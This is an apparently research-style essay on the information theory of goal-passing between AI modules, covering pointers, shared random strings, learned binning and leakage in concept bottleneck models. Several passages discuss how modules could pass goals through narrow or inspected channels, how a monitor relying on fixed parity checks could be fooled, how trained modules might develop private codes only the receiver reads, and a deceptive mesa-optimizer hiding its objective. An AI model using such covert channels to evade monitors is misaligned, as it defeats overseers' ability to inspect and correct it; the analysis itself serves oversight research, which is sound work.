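This general guarantee is loose for small messages. With D at 16, the first two terms come to 24 bits, more than the plain index. The newer method in *Channel Simulation and Distributed Compression with Ensemble Rejection Sampling* (Phan and Khisti, 2025) has a bound of 29 bits in this case. Calculating the message length directly gives a lower figure. One list entry in 65,536 is acceptable, so the position of the first such entry has an entropy of about 17.4 bits, and a suitable code needs at most one bit more on average. The shared string therefore does save bits, but at most 2.6 out of 20.

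The same 17.4 bits would be enough for a catalogue of any size, as long as one in every 65,536 goals was acceptable. Sending a direction that isn't in any catalogue, by pointing to a random direction close to it, would take far more bits because close directions are extremely rare in 4,096 dimensions. Even getting within 60 degrees of the target would take more than 850 bits.

The list doesn't have to be random if the acceptable goals are already scattered through the catalogue at random, because the sender can go through the catalogue in its ordinary order and do just as well. But if all 16 are near the end, that order saves no bits. Any fixed scheme that works for every possible set of 16 needs separate messages for all but 15 of the catalogue's goals, so some sets will need 20-bit messages. With the random list, the average message length is the same for every set.

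### Coordinated action

Two modules may only need to coordinate their actions, without either reproducing the other's goal. *Coordination Capacity* (Cuff, Permuter and Cover, 2009) examines which relations between actions are possible at a given communication rate. If nothing outside the system determines either action, a shared random string lets the modules produce any joint distribution of actions without sending messages. For example, two robot arms could use the string to pick opposite sides of a table at random.

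But if something outside the system determines the first module's action X, as a user's request might, the second module's action Y is independent of X without a message. Achieving the desired relation between X and Y takes at least I(X;Y) bits per action, and over long sequences that rate is enough.

The required rate can be far lower than the rate needed to describe X. In one example, one module receives a random task out of k, and the other has to pick a different one. This requires log₂(k/(k − 1)) bits per decision, which for 16 tasks is 0.093 bits, compared with 4 bits for naming the task. The rate is low because two independent choices would clash only one time in 16. For a single decision, the sender can use one bit to indicate which half of the task list contains its task, and the receiver can pick a task from the other half.

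The modules can achieve these rates without a shared random string if their actions only have to occur together with the right frequencies, which Cuff and colleagues call empirical coordination. As with random bins, at least one value of the string does no worse than the average, so the designer can build that value into both modules.

Strong coordination is more demanding because the whole sequence of actions must be statistically indistinguishable from random draws. This matters when an opponent might exploit a pattern, so two monitoring modules that divide up random inspections could need it. With 16 tasks and no shared string, strong coordination takes 1.91 bits per decision. With at least log₂ 15 = 3.9 shared random bits per decision, the rate falls back to 0.093 bits per decision.

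As this example shows, the shared string can be much longer than the message. Hamdi and Gündüz (2026), in *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination*, find the same pattern in image compression when the decompressed images must be statistically indistinguishable from real ones. Yet they know of no neural compression system reported to need much shared randomness. Their explanation is that the theory tests the full distribution of outputs, whereas real observers inspect a limited number. In their model, fixed codes are enough unless the number of outputs that a critic inspects together grows exponentially with the length of each output. Whether something similar holds for coordination is an open problem. If it does, a pair of modules might pass any realistic inspection without a shared string.

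A shared random string can also help modules with slightly different information agree without sending a message. Suppose two modules each have 16 acceptable goals, 14 of them in common, and each picks whichever of its goals comes first in a shared random shuffle. They agree when the first of their 18 distinct goals to appear is one of the 14 they share, which happens 78% of the time. If they chose independently at random, they would agree about 5% of the time. Sudan and colleagues explain that such methods can always keep the disagreement rate within a factor of two of the lowest possible.

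### Initial weights as the random string

Two modules that started from the same random initialization seem to share a very long random string already, made up of millions or billions of identical random numbers. They would need only a small part of it. Selecting an entry from Newman's list takes about 26 shared random bits for the 65,536-bit directions. For sampling by index, Harsha and colleagues show that the string can be roughly as short as a goal's index, up to a constant factor, if the messages are slightly longer. The modules are therefore unlikely to run short of random bits, but the theorems also impose conditions that trained networks may not meet.

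The two copies of the random string must be identical. Training changes the weights, so modules trained on different tasks no longer share the same random numbers unless both keep the seed or a copy of the original weights. Similar weights are not a full substitute. Sudan and colleagues cite a result by Hans Witsenhausen that two parties with merely correlated data cannot be certain of agreeing on even one random bit without communicating.

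The string must also be independent of the goal. Initial weights meet this condition for goals that arrive from outside, such as a user's request, because those goals do not depend on the training seed. They may not meet it for a goal the system acquired in training, because a different initialization might have led to a different goal. The hash's 1% failure rate is an average over random strings for a fixed goal and shortlist, so it no longer applies if the string influenced the goal. Trained weights are further from the ideal, since they depend on the same data that shaped the catalogue.

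Hamdi and Gündüz add that the string has to be truly random and that the modules need a fresh one for each use. Weights stay the same from one message to the next, so errors that would have been occasional become permanent. If two goals agree on seven fixed parities, a monitor that relies on those parities will confuse them at every check. Anyone who has the weights can search for such pairs, and a training process that rewards a module for passing the check can, in effect, do the same. Modules could reduce this problem by combining the seed with a message counter or, as Cuff and colleagues suggest, using a time stamp as the seed.

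Both modules must also apply the shared random string to the goal by the same procedure, and an ordinary forward pass through random weights does not meet the theorems' assumptions. A good hash function gives any two different inputs the same m-bit label with probability at most 2^(−m), however similar they are, whereas a layer of random weights tends to give similar inputs similar outputs. If a module passes a direction through seven random units and keeps only the sign of each result, two directions at right angles get the same seven signs one time in 128, but two directions 10 degrees apart get the same signs 67% of the time. Such a layer could still check that two modules have roughly the same goal, if nearby directions produce nearly the same behaviour, but it could not reliably detect a small change to a goal, even one with large consequences.

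## Pointers: naming a goal by its place in a shared representation

A goal's position in the shared catalogue is a pointer, a short code that identifies, without describing, an item the receiver already has. An 11-bit hash and a position in a shared random list are also pointers. Experiments on trained models give some idea of how much behaviour a very short code can select.

### What a pointer costs

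Pointing to an item with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. If the receiver has to recognize where each label ends in a stream of bits, no label can be the beginning of another. A label of length L therefore uses up every string that starts with it, which is a fraction 2^(−L) of all strings, and these fractions can add up to at most 1. The average label is shortest when each item's fraction equals its probability, so 2^(−L) = p and L = −log₂ p. For the household robot, recharging has probability 1/2 and a 1-bit label, while waiting has probability 1/8 and a 3-bit label. When −log₂ p is not a whole number, rounding up adds less than one bit.

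With 16 favourite goals in the running example, a favourite takes 5 bits and any other goal takes 21, one more than in the plain index. Shortening the labels of common goals always lengthens those of rare ones, but only slowly, because a label's length grows logarithmically as the goal's prior probability falls. A goal with a prior probability of one in a billion takes only 30 bits. A receiver's prior therefore does little to stop a sender from naming an unusual goal, as long as the catalogue contains it.

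If the receiver stores the catalogue as a plain list, it reads the entry at the position given by the pointer. If it instead composes goals from 20 features, it stores one direction for each feature and adds up those whose bit in the pointer is 1. This reduces storage from 8.6 gigabytes to about 164 kilobytes, but limits the available goals to sums of these 20 directions.

A language model can serve as a catalogue of texts that nobody has listed. The usual technique is arithmetic coding, in which the message is a number between 0 and 1. The receiver runs the model to get a probability for each possible next token, divides the interval from 0 to 1 into slices of those sizes, and takes the token whose slice contains the number. It then repeats this within that slice to find the following token, and so on until the text ends. A text with probability p under the model gets a slice of width p,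 and specifying a number inside that slice takes about −log₂ p bits.

### Paying for the dictionary

A pointer works only if both modules have the list it points into, and the pointer's length doesn't count the bits needed to share that list. Suppose the sender had to transmit the running example's whole list of directions first. The list is 2³⁶ bits long, and each later message saves 65,516 bits compared with a full description. The modules would need about 1.05 million messages, roughly one for every goal on the list, to save as many bits as they spent sending it. Copies of one network don't have to send the list over the channel, because its content was learned in training and the developer copies the weights from a disk before the modules communicate.

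Modules can also add new goals to a catalogue while working. The sender describes a new goal in full the first time, both modules store it, and later messages point to it. If the modules use the goal 100 times, they send an average of about 675 bits per use, which is still far more than 20 bits but about a hundredth of the full description.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, measured how much further text can be compressed when sender and receiver share an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies a larger, frozen model. They sorted real chatbot conversations by topic and trained an adapter for each of ten topics, using the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B. At their average rates, arithmetic coding would compress a 200-token text to about 540 bits with the unmodified model and about 270 bits with the right adapter. Naming one of the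 ten adapters takes at most 4 bits, far fewer than the roughly 270 bits it saves on a single message of that length.

The receiver may not need those 4 bits. A simple search procedure chose the adapter using only the user's prompt, which both sides could have. It picked the right topic just 55% of the time, yet the same text would take only about 300 bits. Adapters for the wrong topic still helped because the topics shared much of their language.

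### One message, a thousand steps

A receiver that remembers its goal needs the pointer only once. If it gets an 11-bit hash and then follows the goal for 1,000 steps, the message averages 0.011 bits per step. A full 65,536-bit description averages 0.066 bits per step over a million steps. A limit on a channel's average rate therefore restricts how often the goal can change but has little effect on how complex the goal can be. To keep new goals from getting through, an auditor has to limit the total number of bits sent over the whole period in which a goal might arrive.

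The saving requires the receiver to remember the pointer. Otherwise, the receiver needs it again at every step, which takes 11,000 bits over the same 1,000 steps. For a language model, an instruction that stays in its context serves as the memory.

The 0.011 figure also applies only if the receiver knows when to expect a new goal. If goals change at unpredictable moments, once in 1,000 steps on average, each step without a message also carries a little information, because it means the old goal still holds. The entropy of the timing is 0.0114 bits per step, slightly more than the average for the pointer.

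With an 11-bit hash, the receiver picks the wrong one of 16 candidates up to 1% of the time, and it would then pursue the wrong goal for all 1,000 steps. The plain 20-bit index never fails and uses only 0.009 bits more per step, so a designer has little reason to save those 9 bits when the goal is long-lived.

### Goals and details that are not in the catalogue

When the catalogue lacks a goal, the sender has to describe it or settle for a nearby entry, and correcting a nearby entry can take thousands of bits, as in the earlier Gaussian example. Combining existing entries takes far fewer bits when it works. Suppose the modules share 16 fixed ways of joining two goals, such as "do the first unless it interferes with the second". Two 20-bit pointers and a 4-bit code for how to join them make a 44-bit message, enough for about 17.6 trillion combinations. Rinberg and colleagues similarly describe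 communication between copies of a model as sending only the difference between what the model would produce anyway and what the sender intends. Experiments would have to show whether a receiver acts sensibly on a combination it never met in training.

A message needs extra bits for particulars even when the general goal is in the catalogue. Suppose a delivery robot has an entry for "take the parcel to a flat in this building". The message must still identify one of 200 flats, which takes 7.6 bits. If the door has a random six-digit code that the robot lacks, sending the code takes another 19.9 bits, as many as choosing among a million goals. Shared training can't shorten the code, because it is unrelated to anything the robot has learned. Similarly, a request to sort some of 1,000 files takes 1,000 bits to specify an arbitrary selection, one for each file, but very few to specify "the files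 changed last week" if the receiver can look up the dates.

### Pointing to an objective in a world model

Hubinger and colleagues apply the idea of a pointer within a single system, a mesa-optimizer with its own objective. They distinguish two ways information about the training objective can enter such a model. Training can adjust the model's own objective until it matches the training objective, in which case the weights have to contain the whole description. Alternatively, the model can learn about the training objective from its inputs, as it learns other facts, and its own objective can "point to" that part of its world model.

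The pointing version may have a shorter description, because the model can fill in parts of the objective from its surroundings each time it runs. Training that favours short descriptions might therefore favour it. However, the model must already represent the training objective before it can point to it, and it uses computation in each run to work the objective out.

Hubinger and colleagues use human evolution to show what happens when the receiver has no representation to point to. Everything evolution specifies about the brain has to pass through DNA, which can carry only limited information. Early humans could not infer from their senses that DNA existed, so an inborn drive to spread their genes would have required an inborn model of DNA. Drives concerning food and pain could have much shorter descriptions because they relate directly to sensory input.

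A world model that contains the training objective can also support deception. A mesa-optimizer that has worked out the training objective might act on it only to avoid modification, while keeping a different objective of its own. An aligned system and a deceptive one could then contain the same information about the training objective but differ in what their own objectives point to. If the world model contained a million possible targets, the difference would be about 20 bits, and an inspector could not interpret those bits without also interpreting the world model. This part of the argument is theoretical, and Hubinger and colleagues call their analysis speculative.

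### A system prompt as one direction

A steering vector is a direction that, when added to a model's activations, shifts its behaviour towards some trait. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the effect of a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before a conversation, a single steering vector can reproduce. Their prompt told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter language model, that it loved cats and thought about them all the time. To compute the vector, they recorded the model's activations at the marker where its reply begins, subtracted the activations under a neutral prompt, and averaged the difference over many requests.

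One test used number sequences that the model had generated under the cat prompt. The model's average loss on these sequences was 0.727 per token without the prompt and 0.586 with it, where a lower loss means better prediction. Adding only the vector, at the single position where the reply begins, lowered the loss from 0.727 to 0.682, about 32% of the reduction the prompt produced.

The vector accounted for much more of the preference for cats itself. Blank and colleagues trained new copies of the model on the number sequences, which can pass on a preference even though the numbers have nothing to do with animals. When they removed the vector's direction from the prompted model as it generated the sequences, the copies picked up almost none of the preference. When they added the vector instead of using the prompt, the copies still picked up a preference for cats. For a model that had learned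 its preference from 400 questions and answers rather than a prompt, the vector reproduced about half of the effect.

Some prompts don't reduce to a vector. The researchers tried 16 animals, and the vectors for four of them (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) never made the model name that animal as its favourite. Strong steering also sometimes made a model name the chosen animal even when asked for its least favourite, so in tests on two further models they counted only settings where this happened less than 10% of the time.

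The vector is small compared with the model's billions of weights, but long for a message. Activations in this model have 3,584 dimensions, so at 16 bits per number the vector takes 57,344 bits. The cat prompt is about 30 tokens, or roughly 500 bits. If two modules both stored vectors for 16 animals, 4 bits would be enough to select one. In the terms of the running example, the vector is a catalogue entry, and the prompt or the 4-bit index is the pointer to it.

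### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, found that a change of 26 bytes could considerably improve a language model's scores in mathematics. Their method, TinyLoRA, leaves the model's weights frozen and adds a correction to each of many weight matrices W:

W′ = W + U S (v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ) Vᵀ.

U, S and V come from a standard decomposition of W, which finds the directions along which the matrix acts most strongly. In the main experiments, the method keeps only the top two directions. Each P is a small, fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers v, which several weight matrices can share. The main experiments again use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 196 matrices to adapt, so a total of 13 numbers is consistent with one number for each group of up to 16 matrices. Each number would then scale a preset change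 to its group.

The researchers trained these numbers by reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The model attempted each problem several times, and the researchers rewarded the attempts that ended in the correct answer. With 13 numbers of 16 bits each, accuracy rose from 76% to 91%, and with 120 numbers it reached 95%. Supervised training, in which the model imitates worked solutions, reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120.

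The size of the improvement depends on which baseline is right. In a second table in the paper, from training on a harder set of problems, the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% with 13 numbers. That is a gain of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 15 by the first account. Morris and colleagues took the second baseline from earlier work and do not explain the discrepancy. The second table also lists 76.0% as the baseline for a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model. Different prompts or rules for reading the answer could change a score that much, and if so, part of the larger gain may come from learning to present answers in the expected form.

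That explanation is less plausible for the harder benchmarks. The average score across six sets of mathematics problems rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained numbers, and to 55.2% when training could change all 7.6 billion weights. The 13 numbers, which total 208 bits, therefore produced about two thirds of the improvement from full training.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only its style had to change, for instance towards longer worked answers. Their other results fit this suggestion. Larger models in the same family needed fewer trained numbers to get within 5% of their best performance, as expected if a richer dictionary allows shorter pointers. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models did. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's original training may have included similar problems, in which case its dictionary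 was unusually well suited to the test.

The 13 numbers, 208 bits in total, fully describe the change only to a receiver that already has the same model. The receiver needs the same frozen weights, about 15 gigabytes, because U, S and V come from them. It also needs the same random matrices P, which it can regenerate from a shared seed, and it needs to know which number belongs to which group of matrices. With different weights or a different seed, the same numbers would produce an unrelated change.

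Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) applies TinyLoRA to a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a robot. It trains between a handful and a few hundred numbers to change how high the robot holds an object while carrying it. This is again a change of style, since the model can already make the robot carry things.

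### A short update can take a long search

The length of an update measures how much information it takes to select the new behaviour, but it is a poor guide to how hard that behaviour was to find. In one training run, the model went through GSM8K's 7,500 training problems three times, making four attempts at each problem per pass, for a total of 90,000 attempts. Each attempt either earned a reward or didn't, which is at most one bit of feedback, so the run used up to 90,000 bits of feedback to set the update's 208 bits. The researchers tried seven learning rates with three random seeds each, so a single update size took 21 runs and almost 1.9 million attempts, each of which could be thousands of tokens long.

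Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, separate the search from the final description. They first train a teacher with a much larger adapter, so that it can explore freely. They then train a student with a TinyLoRA adapter to match the teacher token by token, and round each of the student's trained numbers to one of five levels, which takes about 2.3 bits per number. The students kept 84–97% of their teachers' performance, while their updates compressed to about one fifteen-thousandth of the size. On mathematics, learning from a teacher got about 10% more reward than training the tiny adapter directly for the same number of steps. The tiny adapter could therefore hold a better update than direct training found.

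What a short update does provide is some assurance that the model has not just memorized its training problems, because a few hundred bits have no room for thousands of answers. Zhu and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. If an update takes C bits and training used m problems, then with probability at least 1 − δ, accuracy on new problems of the same kind is lower than on the training problems by no more than about

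√((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m),

provided that the measurement averages over many sampled answers to each problem. For 208 bits, 7,500 problems and δ = 5%, this is about 10 percentage points. For an update of billions of weights, the formula gives a number far above 100% and so guarantees nothing. The guarantee also requires that the original model had not already learned from those same problems, and it does not cover problems of a different kind.

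### Ten yes-or-no answers

A receiver can help build the pointer by asking questions. If each yes-or-no question halves the remaining candidates, each answer supplies one bit, and 20 answers pick out one item from about a million. Rinberg and colleagues tested a version of this with two of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, the small Haiku and the large Opus. Haiku attempts a problem, writes ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, and revises its solution using Opus's answers. The side running Opus can reproduce the questions with its own copy of Haiku, so only the ten answers have to cross the channel. The researchers had in mind a security use, where a powerful model behind a strict limit on outgoing data sends a few bits to a weaker model that writes the full reply.

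Their main result is that on problems Haiku had failed and Opus had solved, Haiku with ten answers recovered 23–72% on the easier benchmarks and 7–38% on the harder ones. But Haiku also gets a second attempt and a structured way of checking its work, which could help even without information from Opus. Rinberg and colleagues therefore ran a control in which Haiku answered its own questions.

| Benchmark | Problems | Recovered, Haiku answers itself | Recovered, Opus answers | Difference in points |
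|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% | +4.2 |
| MATH, algebra | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% | −1.1 |
| MATH, geometry | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% | +9.2 |
| MATH, number theory | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% | +5.5 |
| GPQA (science) | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 0 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% | −3.9 |
| MBPP (programming) | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% | +1.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% | +1.4 |

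Haiku achieved most of the recovery without Opus. The 72% at the top of the headline range comes from 12 number theory problems, where Haiku alone recovered 67%. Across all 557 problems, Haiku recovered about 107 (19%) with its own answers and 118 (21%) with Opus's, so the ten bits from the stronger model added about two percentage points. The clearest gains were in GSM8K and geometry, at about five extra problems each. When gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, replaced Haiku, Opus's answers added between 0.5 and 2.2 points on each of seven benchmarks.

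The transcripts help explain the small difference. In 31% of the recovered problems, Opus answered yes to every question. If Haiku could have predicted each yes with probability 0.8, ten yeses would carry only 3.2 bits by the −log₂ p formula. In another 37%, Opus confirmed most of the points and corrected one or two, such as a misreading of "10 times more than". A single bit could correct a mistake in these cases because Haiku had already put the right alternative into a question.

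It is also unclear how much help Opus had. The main text describes Opus as having the correct answer for reference, while an appendix describes the same results as coming from Opus's own solutions. In a variant where Opus definitely relied on its own solution, and where the exchange could stop early, the average recovery over the eight benchmarks was 22.0% with Opus and 21.9% with Haiku alone. (These averages include problems that Opus had failed too.)

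More bits did not help much either. With 100 questions instead of ten, recovery with Opus's answers rose by 4.3 points on GSM8K but fell slightly in geometry, in programming and on Humanity's Last Exam. Ten answers to fixed questions can lead Haiku to at most 1,024 different revised solutions, and if none of these is correct, no pattern of answers will help. In some failures, Haiku had asked Opus to confirm each step of a solution that was wrong from the start. In programming, it often asked about side issues unrelated to the bug, such as type hints.

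On some benchmarks, better questions helped more than better answers. When Opus wrote the questions as well as answering them, recovery rose from 38% to 52% in programming and from 8% to 13% on Humanity's Last Exam. Rinberg and colleagues use this arrangement to simulate a small model that is better at asking questions. Counted as communication, though, it takes more than ten bits, because Haiku could not have produced those questions itself. Opus would have to send them as text, and a well-chosen question can contain most of the hint.

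Seventeen yes-or-no questions that each halve the range would give a small model the first five decimals of √17, even if it could not work them out, because there are only 100,000 possibilities. Rinberg and colleagues are too pessimistic when they suggest that no sequence of such questions would do this. Haiku's questions were about its own reasoning, which is a poor way to divide up the possible answers. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so Opus could have sent its answer in ten bits, but ten answers to Haiku's questions recovered 7% of the AIME problems.

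## Whether training discovers codes that rely on side information

People designed the parity tables and hash functions described earlier, but two modules trained by gradient descent would have to find a short code without a designer. Small compression networks provide the best evidence that this can happen. Concept bottleneck models, in which one network passes labelled messages to another, provide evidence on the related question of whether training puts information into a channel that its labels don't describe.

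### The first learned binning

In *Learned Wyner-Ziv Compressors Recover Binning*, Ozyilkan, Ballé and Erkip (2023) reported what they believe is the first case of binning that emerged from training. The sender, a small neural network, maps a number x to one label from a fixed set. The receiver, another network, estimates x from the label and a related number y. Picking a single label passes no useful error signal back to the sender, so during training the sender spread its choice over several labels. In testing, it picked only one.

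In the main test, x was y plus Gaussian noise. The sender learned a repeating pattern of labels along the number line, so each label covered several separate intervals. The receiver used y to tell which interval contained x.

A longer paper by the same researchers, *Neural Distributed Compressor Discovers Binning* (2023), replaces the sender's network with a search. For each x, the sender tries every label u and picks the one with the lowest expected cost,

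−log₂ q(u) + λ(x − x̂)².

Here q(u) is the learned frequency of the label, so the first term is the label's length in bits. The second term is the receiver's squared error, and λ sets how many bits a given reduction in error is worth. Nothing in this formula refers to binning.

When y had variance 1 and the noise had variance 0.1, one learned code used 2.00 bits per number and had an average squared error of 0.029. By the standard Gaussian formulas, reaching that error takes at least 2.63 bits without y and at least 0.90 bits with y at the receiver (the Wyner–Ziv limit). The learned code therefore achieved a little over a third of the possible saving. Part of the shortfall arises because the sender encodes one number at a time, whereas the limit assumes long blocks.

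Ozyilkan and colleagues found no binning in the trained sender when they assumed that an ideal Slepian–Wolf coder would compress the labels afterwards. The ideal coder already removed whatever the receiver could fill in, so binning in the sender would have saved no more bits. Training encourages a sender to learn binning only if it penalizes the bits that side information could save.

### When the receiver knows the sign

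The same researchers used a simpler example to compare two kinds of code. The number x comes from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric about zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. The receiver already has the sign of x, so it needs only the size, and the best code gives 2.3 and −2.3 the same label. Since both signs are equally likely, this saves one bit per number when the code is fine-grained.

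The first attempt used a standard neural compressor, of the kind engineers use for images. Its sender network turns x into another real number and rounds it to the nearest integer, which the receiver gets along with the sign. At low rates this did slightly better than the best one-number-at-a-time code that ignores the sign, but at higher rates it did no better. The sender never gave two separate regions the same integer, and the receiver's network didn't use the sign.

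They then used up to 32 unordered labels. This time, the sender learned to give mirror-image intervals the same label. One trained code had an average squared error of 0.144 at 1.10 bits, and another had 0.044 at 1.92 bits. Both match the theoretical best for codes that handle one number at a time.

The sender in this experiment finds the best label by running the receiver's own network on sampled values of the side information that are plausible for the given x. A planning module might not be able to do this. The sender in the first paper was an ordinary trained network and still learned the repeating pattern in the Gaussian test, so binning does not require this ability in general.

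### Smooth functions and unordered labels

Ozyilkan and colleagues attribute the standard compressor's failure to spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn slowly varying functions before abrupt or rapidly repeating ones. A sender whose output is a point on a line tends to give nearby inputs nearby integers. It can reuse an integer for a distant input only if its output reverses direction or jumps. Unordered labels avoid the problem because label 7 is no closer to label 8 than to label 30.

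This is a hypothesis that the experiments do not test in isolation. It fits the Gaussian test well, since a repeating pattern of labels requires a sawtooth function. It fits the sign example less well, because the ideal sender there computes the absolute value of x, which is continuous and takes only two units in a typical network. In the Gaussian test, the standard compressor did learn a mirror-image code at about 2 bits per number, though it saved only half as many bits as the repeating pattern did.

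Another possible obstacle is coordination, because the sender's reuse of labels and the receiver's use of the sign each help only once the other is in place. The unordered code started with an advantage because the researchers had first trained the receiver on random pairings of inputs with labels, about two inputs per label, so many labels already stood for unrelated numbers when the main training began.

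Whatever the cause, later designs have followed the same approach. *Learning-Based Compress-and-Forward Schemes for the Relay Channel* (2024) uses unordered labels for this reason, in a system where a relay forwards a compressed signal to a destination that also receives a related one. *Robust Distributed Compression with Learned Heegard-Berger Scheme* (2024) found the repeating pattern again in a system that must also work without side information.

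For two modules, the result points to a trade-off between continuous and discrete interfaces. If a module sends activations, training probably favours messages that change smoothly with the goal. An inspector could learn to interpret these messages from examples, but the modules miss much of the saving in bits that side information allows. If the module sends discrete symbols, it can more easily use one symbol for several unrelated goals and rely on the receiver's context to tell them apart. Replacing activations with a few symbols narrows the channel, but may also make it easier for training to produce a code that only the receiver can read.

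The experiments are still far smaller than the running example. Their inputs are single numbers, and Ozyilkan and colleagues write that just enlarging the set of labels soon requires too much computation. An 11-bit hash needs 2,048 labels, compared with 16 for a 4-bit message, and the sender has to assign a million goals to them. *Neural Polar Codes for Source Coding* (2026) works with blocks of 8,192 symbols and reaches lower rates when the receiver has side information. But it builds on polar codes, which people designed, so it is weaker evidence that training finds binning unaided.

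### What joint training puts into labelled concepts

A concept bottleneck model also has a sender and a receiver. The sender is an encoder, g, that takes an input x, such as a photograph of a bird, and outputs a value for each of several concepts, such as black wings. The receiver, f, uses only those values to predict the answer y, here the species. People have labeled the training data with the true concept values, c.

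Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe three ways to train such a pair. In independent training, the encoder learns to predict c from x and the reader learns to predict y from c. In sequential training, the encoder learns first and the reader then learns from the encoder's outputs. Joint training adjusts both networks at once to minimize

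λL_c(g(x), c) + L_y(f(g(x)), y),

where L_c is the error in the concepts, L_y is the error in the answer, and λ is the weight on getting the concepts right.

Suppose two species both have black wings, and the encoder outputs 0.9 for one and 0.8 for the other. Both values count as "yes", so the concept error is small. But the reader can use the difference to tell the species apart, and in joint training the reader's error signal pushes the encoder to produce such differences. The lower λ is, the less the training loss penalizes the encoder for shifting its concept values in this way.

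Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from features of a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of those features. During training, the encoder may store signs of spread in the value for tumour grade. If a doctor then corrected the grade, the recommendation would change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

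Extra information can get through in two ways. The message may have more possible values than its labels allow, as when a yes-or-no concept arrives as 0.83. Rounding to 0 or 1 removes these added bits. Alternatively, the message may contain only permitted values that carry a private meaning shared by the two networks, which rounding and bandwidth limits do not remove. Learned binning is a clear example of this second way, because it adds no bits and changes only what the permitted labels stand for.

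### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues define two leakage scores using mutual information. In both, ĉ is the encoder's output and c the true value. Concept-task leakage is the extra information that a concept value has about the answer:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ;y) − I(cᵢ;y)] / H(y)).

Inter-concept leakage is the extra information that two concept values have about each other:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ;ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ;cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

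Both scores run from 0 to 1, and averaging over the concepts gives a figure for the whole model.

For example, suppose two unrelated concepts are each true half the time, and the answer is "yes" if at least one is true. For the first concept, the encoder outputs 0.9 when that concept is true, 0.4 when only the second is true, and 0.1 when neither is. Rounding this output always gives the correct value of the first concept. But the unrounded output also reveals the answer, so the concept-task leakage is 0.62. If the encoder reports the second concept exactly, the inter-concept leakage is 0.41.

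Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose a different measure,

I(y;ĉ|c) = H(y|c) − H(y|ĉ,c),

which counts only what the encoder's outputs reveal about the answer beyond all the true concepts together. In the example it is zero, because the two true concepts already determine the answer. The measures therefore detect different problems. Concept-task leakage is high when a single value reveals more than its own concept does, even if the rest of the message contains that information anyway. The measure of Makonnen and colleagues is above zero only when the concepts as a set leave something out.

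To estimate it, they train one classifier to predict y from c and another to predict y from c and ĉ, then compare their errors. They tested this on artificial data with 50 or 200 concepts, mixing varying amounts of other information into the concept values. The estimates generally rose and fell with the amount added, most reliably with XGBoost classifiers. In a few tests on small data sets, the estimate was negative, which is impossible for true mutual information.

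Leakage can fail to show up at all in ordinary accuracy figures. Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models with nearly the same accuracy, then replaced the encoder's outputs with the true concepts. The last column shows how many percentage points the resulting accuracy was below that of a reader trained on true concepts.

| Data | Models compared | Concept accuracy | Answer accuracy | Shortfall with true concepts |
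|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial table | Probabilities; unbounded scores | 99.3%; 99.5% | 99.0%; 99.1% | 0; 30 |
| Simple 2D shapes | λ = 5; λ = 0.5 | 99.3%; 99.2% | 96.5%; 96.5% | 0; 14 |
| Rendered 3D shapes | λ = 0.1; λ = 0.01 | 100%; 100% | 100%; 100% | 0; 67 |

The 3D shapes model with λ = 0.01 got every concept and every answer right, but its reader was right only about a third of the time when given the true concepts. The leakage scores distinguished the two models in every pair. Across eight data settings, including photographs of birds and images of skin lesions, the correlation between concept-task leakage and this drop in accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. A larger λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it. Removing concepts that the answer depended on increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.

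In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) measure leakage by checking how much better the encoder's concept values predict the answer than the true values do. They start with the concepts least related to the answer and add the others one by one. On a scale from 0 to 1, standard concept bottleneck models had leakage of 0.18 on 3D shapes, 0.41 on celebrity faces and 0.10 on birds. When a vision-language model, rather than people, labelled the faces' concepts, leakage rose to 0.99. The resulting model predicted the celebrities' gender as well as the standard one did, although its concepts were much less accurate.

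In most of the models Debole and colleagues describe, the encoder learned before the reader did, so leakage does not require joint training. An encoder's outputs will usually contain traces of other features of the image, and a reader that learns from those outputs can learn to use any that help. Joint training also rewards the encoder for adding more of these useful traces.

### Extra bits or a private code?

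Most of these measurements show extra bits. In the 3D shapes model, concept accuracy was 100%, so rounding the encoder's outputs would have given the true concepts, and anything else the reader relied on must have been in the fractional parts. Makonnen and colleagues also put the extra information into fractional values in their tests. The result for celebrity faces is harder to classify because the concepts were inaccurate and the values were unrounded, so the networks could have used extra bits, a private meaning or both.

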